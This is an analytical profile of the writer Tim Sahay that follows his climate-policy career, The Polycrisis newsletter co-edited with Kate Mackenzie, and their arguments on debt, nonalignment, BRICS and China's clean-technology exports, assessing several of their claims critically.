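# Tim Sahay: career, The Polycrisis, and the turn to chips and AI

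## Education, campaign work and the start of The Polycrisis, to October 2022

Tim Sahay is a writer and policy researcher who works on climate, trade and world politics. With Kate Mackenzie, a former Financial Times journalist, he edits The Polycrisis, which began in October 2022 as a newsletter from the magazine Phenomenal World. He also co-directs the Net Zero Industrial Policy Lab at Johns Hopkins University, according to Common Wealth, a British think tank. Most of this work concerns geoeconomics and industrial policy. Geoeconomics is the use of trade, finance, energy and technology as instruments of state power, and the study of that use. Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, public finance, tariffs, procurement or planning.

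### From physics to climate campaigns

Sahay comes from Mumbai, trained as a physicist and has a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). As a doctoral student he organized the campus movement for fossil-fuel divestment, which wanted MIT to sell its holdings in coal, oil and gas companies. His biographies don't date the doctorate or mention a first degree. The fullest is from the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington where he became a nonresident senior fellow.

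Sahay's early jobs are also undated. As a fellow at the Charles River Watershed Association, an environmental group in the Boston area, he organized housing advocates to lobby for climate resilience in the city. He worked as a consultant on projects ranging from pollution in India to the energy transition in China. He also advised congressional offices on investment, trade, procurement and industrial policies meant to create jobs, cut pollution and reduce inequality together.

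Sahay's next employer, the Green New Deal Network, had the same combination of aims. The Green New Deal, which Democrats put before Congress as a resolution in 2019, is a plan for very large public investment to cut emissions and create work. The Network brought together 15 national organizations behind the plan, including Greenpeace, the Sierra Club, the Service Employees International Union and the Movement for Black Lives. It started shortly before Joe Biden took office in January 2021. Its founders had in mind a bill to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits, which passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but then failed in the Senate. According to KQED's *Progressives gear up for broad new push on climate action*, the Network's leaders blamed an insider strategy that had left nobody outside Washington to fight for the bill. They planned to put most of their money into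 organizing in the states.

The Network's main bill in Congress was the THRIVE Act, which proposed investing $1 trillion a year for a decade, with at least half of the climate money going to marginalized communities. The draft never used the phrase "Green New Deal". Organizers told The New Republic in spring 2021 that they had dropped it to win over groups and lawmakers wary of it. The change brought no obvious gain in support, as 102 members of Congress had co-sponsored the earlier THRIVE resolution, compared with 117 for the Green New Deal resolutions of 2019.

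Sahay's title was environmental policy strategist in March 2022 and later senior policy manager. A recruitment notice from the Green New Deal Network for a senior policy manager describes a job in state politics that involved collecting model policies, drafting templates for state bills, and helping local coalitions use federal money. But the same notice mentions a second senior policy manager for federal work, and Sahay's advice to congressional offices would fit that job better. It is unclear from his biographies which of the two jobs he held.

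When announcing its plans for 2023, the Green New Deal Network credited itself with helping to secure major climate provisions in the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes clean energy. The law provided roughly $370 billion for energy and climate over ten years, far less than the coalition had asked for. Yoder (2026) reported in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, for the environmental magazine Grist, that the Network closed on 31 December 2025. Sahay had left for Johns Hopkins long before then.

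### Commodity traders and the invasion of Ukraine

While still at the Network, Sahay reviewed *Price Wars*, a book by the sociologist and filmmaker Rupert Russell, for The American Prospect, a left-leaning US political magazine. The review was published on 22 March 2022, a month into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and is listed on Bunk's *Tim Sahay* page as "How High Energy Prices Emboldened Putin". Sahay argues that financial trading makes commodity prices swing, and that when those swings push prices up, oil exporters become bolder.

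The account of the price swings begins with the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, which exempted trading in energy and metals futures and swaps from regulation. The value of these contracts follows the price of a commodity such as oil or copper. Firms such as PIMCO and Credit Suisse then launched funds that tracked commodity prices and sold them as a way to spread risk, because the prices of oil, food and metals had not tended to move together. Sahay argues that they began to do so once the same money was going into all three. An investor who pulls out of such a fund sells wheat along with oil, regardless of the harvest. Traders using borrowed money made the price movements larger, so a bad crop in one region could shift prices on the other side of the world.

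After the housing crash of 2007, large investors moved out of housing and shares and into bonds and commodities. Trillions of dollars left housing, while commodity markets were worth hundreds of billions, so a modest share of that money was enough to push prices up. Food riots followed in 2008. In 2010, after the US Federal Reserve's second round of bond purchases, investors bought commodities again as protection against inflation, and food prices reached a second peak just before the Arab Spring. Sahay relies here on the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam, who found that food prices had triggered the uprisings. Oppression alone could not explain the timing, because the dictators had been oppressive for decades.

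Sahay acknowledges that most analysts explained the food prices by supply and demand, but he counters that world food production was at a record in 2007 and that commodity prices collapsed in 2008 and 2011 while Chinese demand was booming. Neither fact is decisive. A record harvest can still fall short if demand has grown faster, and the review reports that US rules created a large new source of demand by diverting corn into ethanol fuel. Bar-Yam's model could account for the rise only when it included both those rules and speculation. The evidence therefore supports a mixed explanation better than Sahay's flat statement that a flow of money, and not "fundamentals", caused the spike.

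The review then turns from prices to war. One estimate in Russell's book puts Russia's extra income from speculation at up to $580 billion between 2002 and 2012. Such income pays for weapons and for foreign-exchange reserves, which soften sanctions, and rulers get it without having to tax anyone. Tight supply also protects them, because importers hesitate to sanction a seller they cannot replace. Russia had further leverage through natural gas, most of which travels by pipeline, so customers who lose their supply cannot quickly replace it. Russell adds that a leader's growing confidence turns an opportunity for war into a decision to fight. Sahay applies this argument to the winter of 2021–22, when soaring prices had filled the Russian treasury and left Europe acutely dependent on Russian gas.

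The pattern is plausible, and Sahay cites the political scientist Cullen Hendrix, who found that oil exporters take more military risks as prices rise. It fits Georgia better than Yemen. Russia sent tanks into Georgia in 2008, the year oil reached $143 a barrel. Sahay ties the Saudi campaign in Yemen to the oil peak of 2014, but it began in March 2015, when the price had already fallen by about half. A bigger gap, in the case of Ukraine, is that Sahay doesn't estimate how much of the 2021 price rise came from speculators. The review therefore makes a stronger case that high prices helped Putin than that Wall Street caused them.

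Sahay criticizes Russell for a conspiratorial streak, especially in a passage that describes hedge funds and the Somali militant group al-Shabaab as "working together" to create a famine. Sahay replies that traders profit from chaos without having to plan it. The review's remedies are mostly regulatory: limits on the positions speculators can hold, trading in the open instead of privately between banks, and public buying and selling to steady the prices of essentials, as the US government already does with its oil reserve. The review also presents clean energy as a permanent way to lower household bills.

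### Mackenzie, Phenomenal World and the first essay

The review already uses the word "polycrisis" for the upheavals that followed the crash of 2008. Seven months later, the word became the name of Sahay's publication with Kate Mackenzie. She had spent a decade at the Financial Times in London and Sydney, where she was founding editor of its energy blog, FT Energy Source. Between 2014 and 2019 she ran the finance programmes of two Australian climate non-profits, then wrote a column for Bloomberg Green called "Stranded Assets", the usual term for investments that lose value as economies give up fossil fuels. She also co-wrote a guide to climate scenarios for the finance industry, according to the Centre for Policy Development's *Kate Mackenzie* page. In October 2021 she published an essay on climate diplomacy and global finance in Phenomenal World.

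That magazine had started in 2018 as a blog on applied social science, run by staff of the Jain Family Institute, an applied research organization, and grew into a journal of political economy. The institute still published it when The Polycrisis began. (By 2026 the magazine was calling itself a nonprofit project, and its *About* page no longer named the institute.) Geoeconomics was already a familiar subject there. The Jain Family Institute's *Phenomenal World* page lists an August 2020 panel on geoeconomics and the balance of payments, moderated by the economic historian Adam Tooze, who did more than anyone else to popularize the word "polycrisis."

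A polycrisis is a set of simultaneous crises that worsen one another and together do more harm than they would separately. In a postscript to the first edition of the newsletter *The Polycrisis*, dated 20 October 2022, Mackenzie and Sahay (2022) trace the word from the French theorist Edgar Morin through Jean-Claude Juncker, who used it in 2016 as president of the European Commission, to Tooze. Most of the short essay above the postscript shows how one problem contributed to the next.

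It begins with the debts of poorer countries. The pandemic cut the foreign income of dozens of them and raised their health spending, and by late 2021, while rich countries enjoyed a lull, these countries were sliding towards default. Energy was already expensive. China had cut back its coal-fired power, which raised demand for imported gas, and then Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Western sanctions made the shortage much worse. Europe and the richer Asian economies bid against each other for the available gas. Pakistan had weeks of rolling power cuts. Bangladesh rationed gas but still suffered a grid collapse in October 2022, which left more than a hundred million people without power.

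Central banks made the damage worse by raising interest rates to fight inflation. Higher US rates tend to strengthen the dollar, so a country that buys fuel and grain in dollars pays more in its own currency. Mackenzie and Sahay mention only the last step in this process, that financial trouble in rich economies would push food and energy further out of reach of countries short of dollars. Weather disasters, more frequent and more severe as the climate warms, added to these problems.

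The photograph above the essay shows a protest in Colombo, Sri Lanka, in March 2022, during a debt crisis that had made food and fuel unavailable or extremely expensive. Mackenzie and Sahay do not discuss Sri Lanka in the text, but it illustrates their argument well. The pandemic kept tourists away, so the country lost dollars it needed to pay for imports and repay foreign creditors. Fuel prices then jumped, and in April the government stopped paying its foreign debt. But an account based on outside shocks can miss the effects of domestic policy. Sri Lanka's government had made the collapse worse by cutting taxes steeply in 2019 and banning chemical fertilizer in 2021.

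The essay presents poorer countries as actors as well as victims. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, had just proposed the Bridgetown Agenda, a plan for debt reform and more lending by international institutions. Larger middle-income countries were playing one bloc off against another to secure minerals and chips, a strategy Sahay had already written about and the newsletter would cover at length.

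### Does "polycrisis" name a cause?

An account of how crises aggravate one another can leave out why they arose. In *Capitalism and the polycrisis* (2026), the economist Thomas Palley compares two explanations for six crises: economic instability, inequality, AI and robotics, a drift towards "proto-fascism", US militarism and ecological damage. In the "bad apples" explanation, each crisis has its own origin, although one may worsen another, as when automation widens inequality. In the "bad barrel" explanation, which Palley favours, capitalism produces all six. He places Tooze in the bad apples camp, whose members can treat the crises one by one and leave the economic system as it is. The Marxist philosopher Helena Sheehan is harsher. In *Polycrisis* (2026), published by Socialist Voice, she argues that Tooze sees how the crises are entangled but backs away from asking what drives them.

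Both critics are criticizing Tooze, and their charge only partly fits Mackenzie and Sahay. In their first essay, Mackenzie and Sahay blame creditors (rich governments, development banks, bondholders and China) for failing to head off the debt crisis. The United States dominates the financial system, other wealthy countries have outsized influence in it, and Mackenzie and Sahay hold that the climate crisis cannot be solved without a reckoning between the global North and South. They also warn that talk of a polycrisis must not become an excuse for the powerful. Their argument amounts to a common cause for much of the suffering they describe, unequal access to dollars and credit, which explains why Bangladesh had blackouts while Europe, facing the same gas shortage, mostly paid higher bills.

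It does not explain the invasion, the virus or the warming, and Palley could fairly object that debt reform leaves the underlying cause in place. But the cause he proposes, capitalism, does not easily account for the timing, since it was also present in calmer years. Palley answers that the free-market era since 1980 brought the crises to the surface, which narrows the timing only to four decades. Explaining why so much went wrong in 2022 still requires tracing the links between the crises, as Mackenzie and Sahay do.

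In March, Sahay had offered a stronger candidate for a shared cause: deregulated commodity trading. The review of Russell's book describes how it connects a housing crash in the United States to bread prices in Tunisia and, through oil income, to Russian tanks. Oddly, the October essay does not mention speculation. It attributes the gas shortage to idle coal plants in China, a war and sanctions.

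## What the newsletter argued about debt, trade and nonalignment, 2022–2024

A month before the first newsletter, Sahay published *Non-alignment* (Sahay 2022), an essay on why large developing countries would not join the sanctions on Russia. At the end, he again blamed deregulated commodity markets. He wrote the essay alone for GREEN, the journal of a French think tank. Phenomenal World republished a revised version that November, and Mackenzie and Sahay later called it their inaugural essay. Sahay also wrote an article for *Foreign Policy*.

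### What a middle power gains by refusing to choose

A nonaligned state refuses to side with one great power so that it can bargain with all of them. The Cold War movement of that name had a moral programme of decolonization, anti-racism and nuclear disarmament, but Sahay sees no such programme in the new version. Countries such as India, Indonesia and Brazil stayed neutral over Ukraine because neutrality gave them something to bargain with. They wanted technology, advanced weapons, a stronger position in trade talks, easier terms on their debts to Western and Chinese creditors, and food, fuel and fertilizer from Russia and China. A country gets more of these if it can credibly threaten to turn to another power.

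Sahay's main example is India in the spring of 2022. China's foreign minister visited Delhi in March, and the president of the European Commission followed in April. In May Prime Minister Narendra Modi toured Germany, Denmark and France, and returned with a €10 billion German green partnership, Nordic wind and solar deals, and French commitments on hydrogen and military aircraft. Japan had already agreed to invest $42 billion. The Indian conglomerate Reliance was refining Russian crude and selling diesel to the West while buying stakes in Danish, German, Norwegian, American and Dutch clean-energy firms. Indonesia bargained with nickel. After it banned exports of the raw ore in 2020, Chinese companies set up joint ventures there and brought the process that makes battery-grade metal.

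This sequence of visits doesn't prove that neutrality won India the concessions, because India is also useful to the West as a counterweight to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, suggested that the White House had accepted India's friendship with Russia because India was moving closer to the United States on China. That explanation is compatible with Sahay's own view that developing countries would probably agree to help contain China, but not China and Russia together. If so, India was bargaining as a partly aligned country, and a country that has no quarrel with China has less to offer the United States.

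Sahay also overstates the neutral countries' share of the world's population. In the essay he names eight, including China itself, and predicts that they will have three-quarters of the world's people by 2030. They have about 3.6 billion, which is less than half of the world's population.

Sahay sees limits to what nonalignment can achieve. The United States and its allies control the payment systems, data networks and advanced technologies that other economies depend on. Sahay cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who call coercion through control of such systems "weaponized interdependence". When the United States threatened buyers of Russian arms with sanctions, Indonesia dropped a plan to buy Sukhoi fighter jets, even though Russia had offered to accept palm oil as payment, and turned to American and French jets instead. India, however, took delivery of Russian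 air-defence missiles in 2021 despite similar threats.

India faced a harder test in August 2025, when President Trump raised the US tariff on Indian goods to 50%, partly as punishment for buying Russian oil. Russia's share of India's oil imports had risen from 2% in 2021 to around 40%. The Biden administration had criticized the trade but tolerated it because it helped keep the oil market stable. *India in the New Global Order* (Shende 2025), a guest essay for The Polycrisis by a colleague of Sahay's at Johns Hopkins, describes India turning back to China from a position of weakness. India was poorly placed to play the two powers off against each other because China was also willing to punish it. India's trade deficit with China had reached $99 billion, and China had at various points blocked exports of tunnel-boring machines, fertilizers and factory equipment.

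The setback was temporary. Jayakumar (2026), in *India’s Middle-Power Dilemma*, quotes an early 2026 Wall Street Journal headline that credited India's "middle-power strategy" with winning a reprieve from the tariffs. But Shah (2026), in *India’s middle-power dilemma*, argues that India would do better to join other middle powers in defending common rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) had already called it a mistake to assume that a country keeps its autonomy by refusing to align.

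Sahay's eight countries are a small part of the trend. Boston University's *Heine on the Rise of Active Non-Alignment in a Divided World* summarizes a parallel theory by the diplomat Jorge Heine, who counts at least 101 states trying to profit from neutrality. Most have neither India's market nor Indonesia's nickel. Many were also deep in debt, and much of what Mackenzie and Sahay wrote together over the next two years was about what such countries could get.

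### Development banks that lend less than they could

One possible source of money was the multilateral development banks, such as the World Bank. Governments own these banks, which borrow cheaply on bond markets and lend the money to poorer countries. In *Development Bank Self-Sabotage*, Mackenzie and Sahay (2022) argue that the banks could lend far more without new money from their owners.

The argument depends on callable capital, the large part of a development bank's capital that governments don't pay in but promise to supply if the bank ever needs it. According to GlobalCapital's *Capital innovation will take MDBs some way, but not all*, most of the banks set their lending limits as if that promise did not exist, which reduces how much they can lend. They are cautious because they want to keep their AAA credit ratings, the highest available, which hold down their borrowing costs.

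Mackenzie and Sahay take their main figures from a report for the G20 group of large economies, which they say the World Bank tried to suppress. The report found that the three big rating agencies judge development banks by different methods. A hypothetical bank could triple its lending and keep its AAA rating from one agency, but it could lend only 34% more under the second agency's method and 11% more under the third's. They fairly take these differences as evidence that the ratings are opaque and inconsistent, but a bank that wants to keep all three ratings can increase its lending by only 11%. They also report that the banks together might free up as much as a trillion dollars without a downgrade. GlobalCapital attributes an estimate of that size to a single agency, S&P, in 2016.

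Their other proposal is wider use of a database in which the banks have pooled their records of loan defaults since 2009. Mackenzie and Sahay think this could reduce the cost of capital for energy and infrastructure. Neither reform addresses the objection that a country which cannot repay its debts may need cancellation more than another loan. They turned to that problem in a 2023 essay on what they called a "gigantic austerity drive", with two billion people living under budget cuts as their governments followed the demands of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

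Mackenzie and Sahay rightly warned readers not to become too fond of technical solutions to political problems, since the governments that own the banks would still have to agree. In July 2023 Summers and Singh (2023), the chairs of a G20 expert group, wrote that the banks' payments had still not kept pace with needs. That summer the Biden administration asked Congress for an extra $3.3 billion for the World Bank, expecting it to support about $50 billion in new loans, but the request stalled.

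### Industrial policy for American workers

While the banks moved slowly, the United States was spending heavily at home. In an April 2023 speech, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended subsidies, local-content rules and public investment, all of which earlier administrations had told other countries to avoid. Commentators called this the "New Washington Consensus", after the free-market programme that Washington had long recommended to poorer countries. In Phenomenal World's *A New Foreign Policy* (2023), Mackenzie and Sahay argue that the new consensus allowed other countries to copy these policies but did not give them the means to do so.

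The United States issues the world's main reserve currency, so it can run large deficits to pay for subsidies and still find lenders. Its huge consumer market also helps it attract factories. Most developing countries depend on expensive foreign capital that can leave quickly, and when they run short they face the IMF's conditions. A government that is cutting its budget can do little with permission to subsidize. In spring 2023 the White House was claiming more than $225 billion of investment in clean energy and electric vehicles and $200 billion in chips. European and East Asian companies were reportedly moving planned plants to the United States to collect the subsidies. The White House totals include projects that companies had only announced, so they are better evidence that the subsidies attracted companies than that factories were built.

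The G7, a group of rich democracies, had little to offer in return. Its finance ministers supported a World Bank scheme to help developing countries make parts for electric vehicles, solar panels and batteries, but the scheme's timetable was vague. It recommended tax incentives, subsidies and guarantees, the tools that indebted governments can least afford. The ministers did not address technology transfer.

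Sullivan's defence was political. He had co-written a 2020 Carnegie report, based on research in Colorado, Nebraska and Ohio, which held that the United States had to address its problems at home before it could lead abroad. On this view, a government that loses its voters will soon be unable to give foreign aid. Mackenzie and Sahay take the point seriously but reply that nobody in Washington had produced a comparable plan for reconciling security and prosperity in poorer countries. The stalled World Bank money shows how hard such a plan would have been to pass. Trump's election victory in November 2024 also suggests that the subsidies had not secured the domestic support that was supposed to come first.

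Li (2024), from a Chinese foreign-policy institute, makes the harsher charge that the new consensus was a tool for preserving American hegemony. Mackenzie and Sahay define hegemony as the ability to get others to follow. By that definition, the programme was a poor tool because it offered followers so little.

### What BRICS could win for smaller states

In August 2023 the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) met in Johannesburg and invited six more to join: Argentina, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In *Grievance and Reform* (Phenomenal World, 2023), Mackenzie and Sahay disagreed with most Western commentators, who thought the group was stagnant, divided and united only by resentment of the United States. They argued that so many countries wanted to join because membership strengthened their threat to take their business elsewhere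 if they failed to get reform at the World Bank or the IMF.

Mackenzie and Sahay expected BRICS to matter mainly by provoking "more meaningful cooperation from the richest countries", rather than through its own money. Its development bank had lent $33 billion in eight years, compared with $78 billion from the World Bank in 2022 alone and nearly half a trillion dollars from China's own policy banks. A common currency was a "non-starter", and China held almost 40% of the votes in the group's emergency fund, which was modelled on the IMF.

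They answered the sceptics by pointing to the actions of Western officials. Sullivan was lobbying Congress for more World Bank and IMF money as "strategically necessary", and had recently visited India, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Egypt. In June 2023 Modi won American technology transfers for products from jet engines to chips, a month after the G7 ministers had passed over technology transfer. Brazil had no border dispute to deter it from working with China, and persuaded the Chinese carmaker BYD to build a plant in Bahia that could make 150,000 vehicles a year.

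These are good examples of bargaining by large countries, but the evidence is much weaker for the smaller and poorer ones that the essay's subtitle asks about. Ethiopia won a one-year suspension of its debt payments to China, but through a G20 process and before joining BRICS. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Zambia, which mine metals that batteries need, had only a vague memorandum with the United States, while Australia and Canada were receiving billions in mining investment. Even South Africa, a BRICS member since 2010, was struggling to use the $8.5 billion in cheap loans that rich countries had promised for replacing its coal plants. South Africans were instead buying Chinese solar panels for their roofs, and rooftop capacity quadrupled in a year.

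The larger membership was also less solid than it had looked in Johannesburg. *Can BRICS Rise in a World Threatened by War?* (Shidore, 2024) lists only nine members in October 2024, without Argentina or Saudi Arabia. India still wanted to reform the existing institutions, while China wanted alliances that could replace Western power. From the left, ZNetwork's *dispelling the multipolar myth* objects that reform at the World Bank and the IMF has since reversed. That is a serious objection if BRICS was supposed to matter by provoking reform. Mackenzie and Sahay had hedged, writing that the group would have this effect "if it can achieve it". Phenomenal World's *BRICS in 2025* (2025) turned to a contest between two energy systems inside the group.

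### Readers, interviews and the weekly Dispatch

Mackenzie and Sahay made most of these arguments in a roughly monthly column. They also published interviews, including an early one with Isabella Weber, an economist who had studied how China freed some prices while keeping control of others. That subject was close to the public price stabilization that Sahay had recommended in the review of *Price Wars*.

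By mid-2024 Sahay and Mackenzie were also sending out the Polycrisis Dispatch, which they describe as a weekly newsletter on economics, geopolitics, energy, trade, climate change and development. It is looser than the essays. *UK election, Carnegie panel, and a lot of things* (2024), for example, has notes on British austerity, a question to readers about how to track IMF negotiations, and news of a book club and reader meetups in Delhi, New York, Chicago and Washington. The economist Lara Merling joined them that autumn, and they announced this in the Dispatch of 15 November 2024, as Sahay was leaving for the G20 summit in Brazil. By late January 2025 the three were preparing the year's first long essay.

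Influential writers noticed the newsletter within months. In spring 2023 David Wallace-Wells, who writes on climate for the New York Times, recommended it as "one of the best places to read about" the new nonalignment, according to Jain Family Institute's *The Polycrisis in the New York Times*. He then shared the essay on the New Washington Consensus. Adam Tooze featured the newsletter's work on his podcast on 25 May and in his own newsletter the next day, according to Jain Family Institute's *The Polycrisis in the news*. The institute published the magazine and was advertising its success, so these mentions are better evidence of the newsletter's reach than of the quality of its arguments.

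On 1 July 2024 Mackenzie and Sahay joined Wallace-Wells and Noah Gordon of the Carnegie Endowment for an online panel, *Our Polycrisis Summer* (2024). Sahay said the newsletter was meant to be a "pidgin" in which specialists on security, climate and commodities could teach one another the basics. Each speaker brought one story. Gordon described water shortages in Mexico City. Wallace-Wells calculated from official US estimates that American emissions do about a trillion dollars of damage a year, most of it abroad. Mackenzie argued that oil companies and exporters were already preparing for falling demand, whatever they said in public.

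Sahay's story was the fall in the price of solar panels, from about 30 cents per watt to 11 in three years. People in Lebanon and South Africa were buying them to escape power cuts. Sahay argued that an exporter cannot use a panel as a weapon once it is installed, because it keeps producing electricity. That is an advantage over imported gas, since dependence on it had led to blackouts in Pakistan and Bangladesh in 2022. But buyers have to pay for panels upfront, and Mackenzie pointed out that much of the global South lacks the capital. She added that a new Emirati climate fund, which might have helped, was buying shares for profit instead of making grants or cheap loans.

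At the end of 2024 Mackenzie and Sahay wrote about the pandemic again. The essay "How Covid Shaped Climate Policy", which Bunk lists under both names, appeared in the climate publication Heatmap on 18 December. Two days later, in the Polycrisis Dispatch, they asked what five years of Covid had changed in the politics and economics of climate, and what had stayed the same.

*Grievance and Reform* calls the vaccine shortage of 2020–21 the precursor of the energy crisis, because in both cases rich countries outbid poor ones for something scarce. The comparison is imperfect, since rich governments also refused to waive vaccine patents, and no waiver could have produced more gas. The pandemic's effect on public budgets is clearer. In Europe, it led to looser rules on common borrowing and state aid, which made room for green industrial policy. Poorer countries came out of the pandemic closer to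 default, so their governments had less to invest just as rich ones began to subsidize green industry.

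## The Johns Hopkins lab and clean technology as geopolitics, 2024–2026

At the July 2024 panel, Sahay focused on the falling price of solar panels. Over the next two years, he and Mackenzie developed this into an argument about world power. Some of their evidence came from the Net Zero Industrial Policy Lab at Johns Hopkins University, where Sahay worked after the Green New Deal Network.

### The lab and its publications

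The Net Zero Industrial Policy Lab works with governments and companies on the industrial side of the energy transition, and collects data on who makes what. Its *Atlas of the Global Clean Industrial Base* uses trade records from 1995 to 2024 to follow ten technologies, including batteries and wind turbines, from the mine to final assembly across 200 countries.

Sahay directs the lab with Bentley Allan, an associate professor of political science at Johns Hopkins. Kus (2025), writing for an economic sociology website, calls them co-directors, although the Carnegie Endowment's *Bentley Allan* page lists Allan as director. Sahay's biographies don't say when he joined. Convergence's undated podcast interview *Flows and Chokepoints with Tim Sahay* introduces him as co-director, and its description of a US economy "supposedly doing better than ever" suggests a date around 2024.

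Sahay co-wrote three lab papers published in 2025. In February, Guerra, Sahay and colleagues (2025) argued in *Seizing Brazil’s opportunities in the energy transition* that Brazil has the minerals, renewable power and industrial base to lead in biofuels, low-carbon steel, wind turbines and aircraft by 2050. Sahay, Bandara and ten colleagues then published *Principles for Cooperation and Competition in a World of Industrial Policy* (2025). In a version for the T20, a group of think tanks that advises the G20, Sahay and Bandara (2025) proposed seven principles, including non-discrimination and time limits on support. Governments would first adopt the principles as non-binding rules. Non-discrimination may be the hardest to apply, since much industrial policy favours local producers. The third paper, Allan, Goldberg and colleagues' *Mapping the Global Race for Clean Energy Manufacturing* (2025),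 introduced a tool for exploring countries' industrial capabilities.

### Chinese factories abroad

Xiaokang Xue, a fellow at the lab, and Mathias Larsen of the London School of Economics wrote the lab's widely reported study of September 2025, "China's Green Leap Outward". Sahay is not a named author. Larsen and Xue say in their summary that they merged public datasets, checked the entries by hand and counted every clean-technology factory that Chinese companies had announced abroad between 2011 and mid-2025. They left out loans, power stations and factories inside China.

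Larsen and Xue found 461 projects, worth at least $227 billion and perhaps as much as $250 billion. Chinese companies announced 387 of them from 2022 onwards, including a record 165 in 2024. Larsen and Xue value the 387 at more than $210 billion, or 88% of the total. That percentage fits a total of about $239 billion, midway between their two estimates.

Solar factories dominated China's overseas green manufacturing before the pandemic, but battery materials now take the most capital, according to Dialogue Earth's *China’s green tech manufacturing surges overseas*. Southeast Asia has the most projects, and Indonesia attracts battery-material plants because of its nickel. Morocco makes battery components for European supply chains, and the Gulf states are getting solar and hydrogen equipment factories. Hungary, Spain, Brazil and Egypt are smaller hubs.

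For *The Belt and Road 2.0*, published on 19 September 2025, Sahay interviewed Larsen about the findings. The title refers to the Belt and Road Initiative, under which Chinese state banks lent poorer countries money for infrastructure until lending collapsed around 2020. Sahay asked whether Chinese firms or host governments were driving the new investment. Larsen named three motives for the firms: selling in the host country, reaching a third market that puts tariffs on goods from China, and getting raw materials. But most would rather build at home and export, and they go abroad because governments put tariffs on Chinese goods or require local production.

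This answer supports Sahay's earlier view that a country can bargain if it has a large market or something China needs. It is also relevant to the debt problem Mackenzie and Sahay had been writing about since 2022. When a Chinese carmaker borrows to build a factory in Brazil, the company owes the debt, not the Brazilian government.

Larsen called the new wave "all private". BYD, for instance, raised money for its foreign plants by selling shares in Hong Kong, and what Chinese officials told Larsen suggested that nobody in Beijing was adding up the total. But Chinese industrial policy and public finance had helped these firms grow, and Larsen and Xue report that Gulf governments support factories by promising to buy their output.

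Larsen also compared the investment with the Marshall Plan, the US aid programme that rebuilt Western Europe after 1945 and cost about $200 billion in today's money. The US delivered that money, mostly as grants, whereas the Chinese figure consists of company announcements, and most of the factories were not yet operating. Larsen and Xue expected fewer new projects in 2025 than the record number in 2024.

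### Petrostate and electrostate

Phenomenal World published the Polycrisis essay "BRICS in 2025" on 5 July 2025, two months before the interview. "BRICS in 2025" describes a contest within the group between members that depend on selling oil and gas, such as Russia and Iran, and members that are replacing those fuels. Fossil fuels already supplied less than half of the bloc's electricity. The oil and gas exporters need customers to keep buying fuel, while China, the main seller of the equipment that replaces it, wants to help those customers buy less.

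China was also exporting engineering and whole supply chains, and the larger members could bargain for a share. Bahia, where BYD took over a former Ford plant, negotiated a research centre and targets for local production. The United Arab Emirates won transfers of intellectual property, helped by Western tariffs that left Chinese firms needing other markets. Smaller countries mostly remained customers. According to the essay, no system of finance, trade and technology transfer yet existed to support the new model.

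Mackenzie and Sahay took the argument to a podcast, whose first season, "Electric World Order", ran for five episodes from 25 March to 21 April 2026, according to their episode notes. They presented the United States as a petrostate and China as an electrostate, a country whose economic strength rests on making and using electrical technology. They had planned the season before the United States and Israel attacked Iran and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas.

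In Mackenzie and Sahay's *Demand destruction*, the Cambridge political economist Helen Thompson offered an explanation for why the United States, whose government doesn't depend on oil revenue, would want other countries to keep burning oil. American presidents have long used energy to discipline allies. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Eisenhower forced Britain to stop its war against Egypt by denying it the emergency dollars it needed to buy oil. China's dependence on imported oil gives Washington a similar hold over its main rival. Electrification would weaken that hold. Sahay had already used the Suez comparison in "Escaping the permanent Suez", a report written with Ben Judah and Shahin Vallée, which urged Europe to overhaul its economic policies and secure minerals for clean energy. The Atlantic Council's *Report launch* took place in January 2024.

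Thompson was less sure than the hosts about the future of oil. She said demand might peak in the 2030s, but nobody knows whether a long plateau or a steep fall would follow, and the two would have very different consequences. She also doubted that anyone in power would give up on oil.

### How the war changed the argument

*Dawn of the Electric World Order*, published by Phenomenal World on 8 May 2026, is the fullest version of the case. Mackenzie and Sahay begin by pointing out that three-quarters of the world's people live in countries that import more fossil fuel than they export, at a combined cost of $1.7 trillion a year. After two wars in four years, these countries knew that supplies could fail. In the 1970s they had few substitutes for oil, but by 2026 they could buy Chinese solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles, all cheaper than during the gas crisis of 2022. Chinese factories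 were running at about half their capacity, so they could meet a sudden rush of orders.

Mackenzie and Sahay therefore expect the shock to destroy some demand for oil and gas permanently. A household that buys an electric car during a fuel shortage will still have it when petrol is cheap again. Governments and companies were also acting. France announced $10 billion in subsidies for electric vehicles and heat pumps in April, and a Vietnamese conglomerate dropped a planned LNG terminal in favour of renewable power. Mackenzie and Sahay made the same case in *This oil shock won't be like the others*, an episode of the energy podcast Volts, where they discussed why the crisis was pushing countries towards electrification instead of a drilling boom.

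American oil companies seemed to agree that high prices wouldn't last. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, about half of respondents expected US output to rise in 2026, but by no more than 250,000 barrels a day. The war had removed a net 8 to 10 million barrels a day. The survey is good evidence against a US drilling boom but weaker evidence for electrification, because the companies also had reason to fear a quick peace or a change of policy in Washington.

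Mackenzie raised the best doubts herself in *US oil is not winning the Iran war*, her episode with Sahay that opened a bonus season on 28 April. She said a country that orders heat pumps today will still need nearly as much gas next month. China's solar exports reached a record in March, but a tax rebate for exporters was about to expire, so some firms were probably shipping early. Sahay replied that electric car sales left little room for doubt, as they had risen by 50% in Brazil in a year and tripled in Mexico.

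His next calculation overstates how much oil electric vehicles save. Sahay said that every million electric vehicles cut oil demand by 0.1 million barrels a day, so the 20 million sold in a year would cut it by 2 million. He credited the figure to Alex Turnbull, a commodities investor who had been a guest on the podcast. But Turnbull had said that it takes about 30 million vehicles to displace one million barrels a day, so 20 million would displace about 0.7 million. Turnbull's figure is more plausible. A petrol car that burns 1,600 litres a year uses about ten barrels, so a million such cars use less than 0.03 million barrels a day. Electric vehicles do reduce oil demand, as Sahay argued, but at this rate one year's sales replace less than a tenth of the oil lost in the war.

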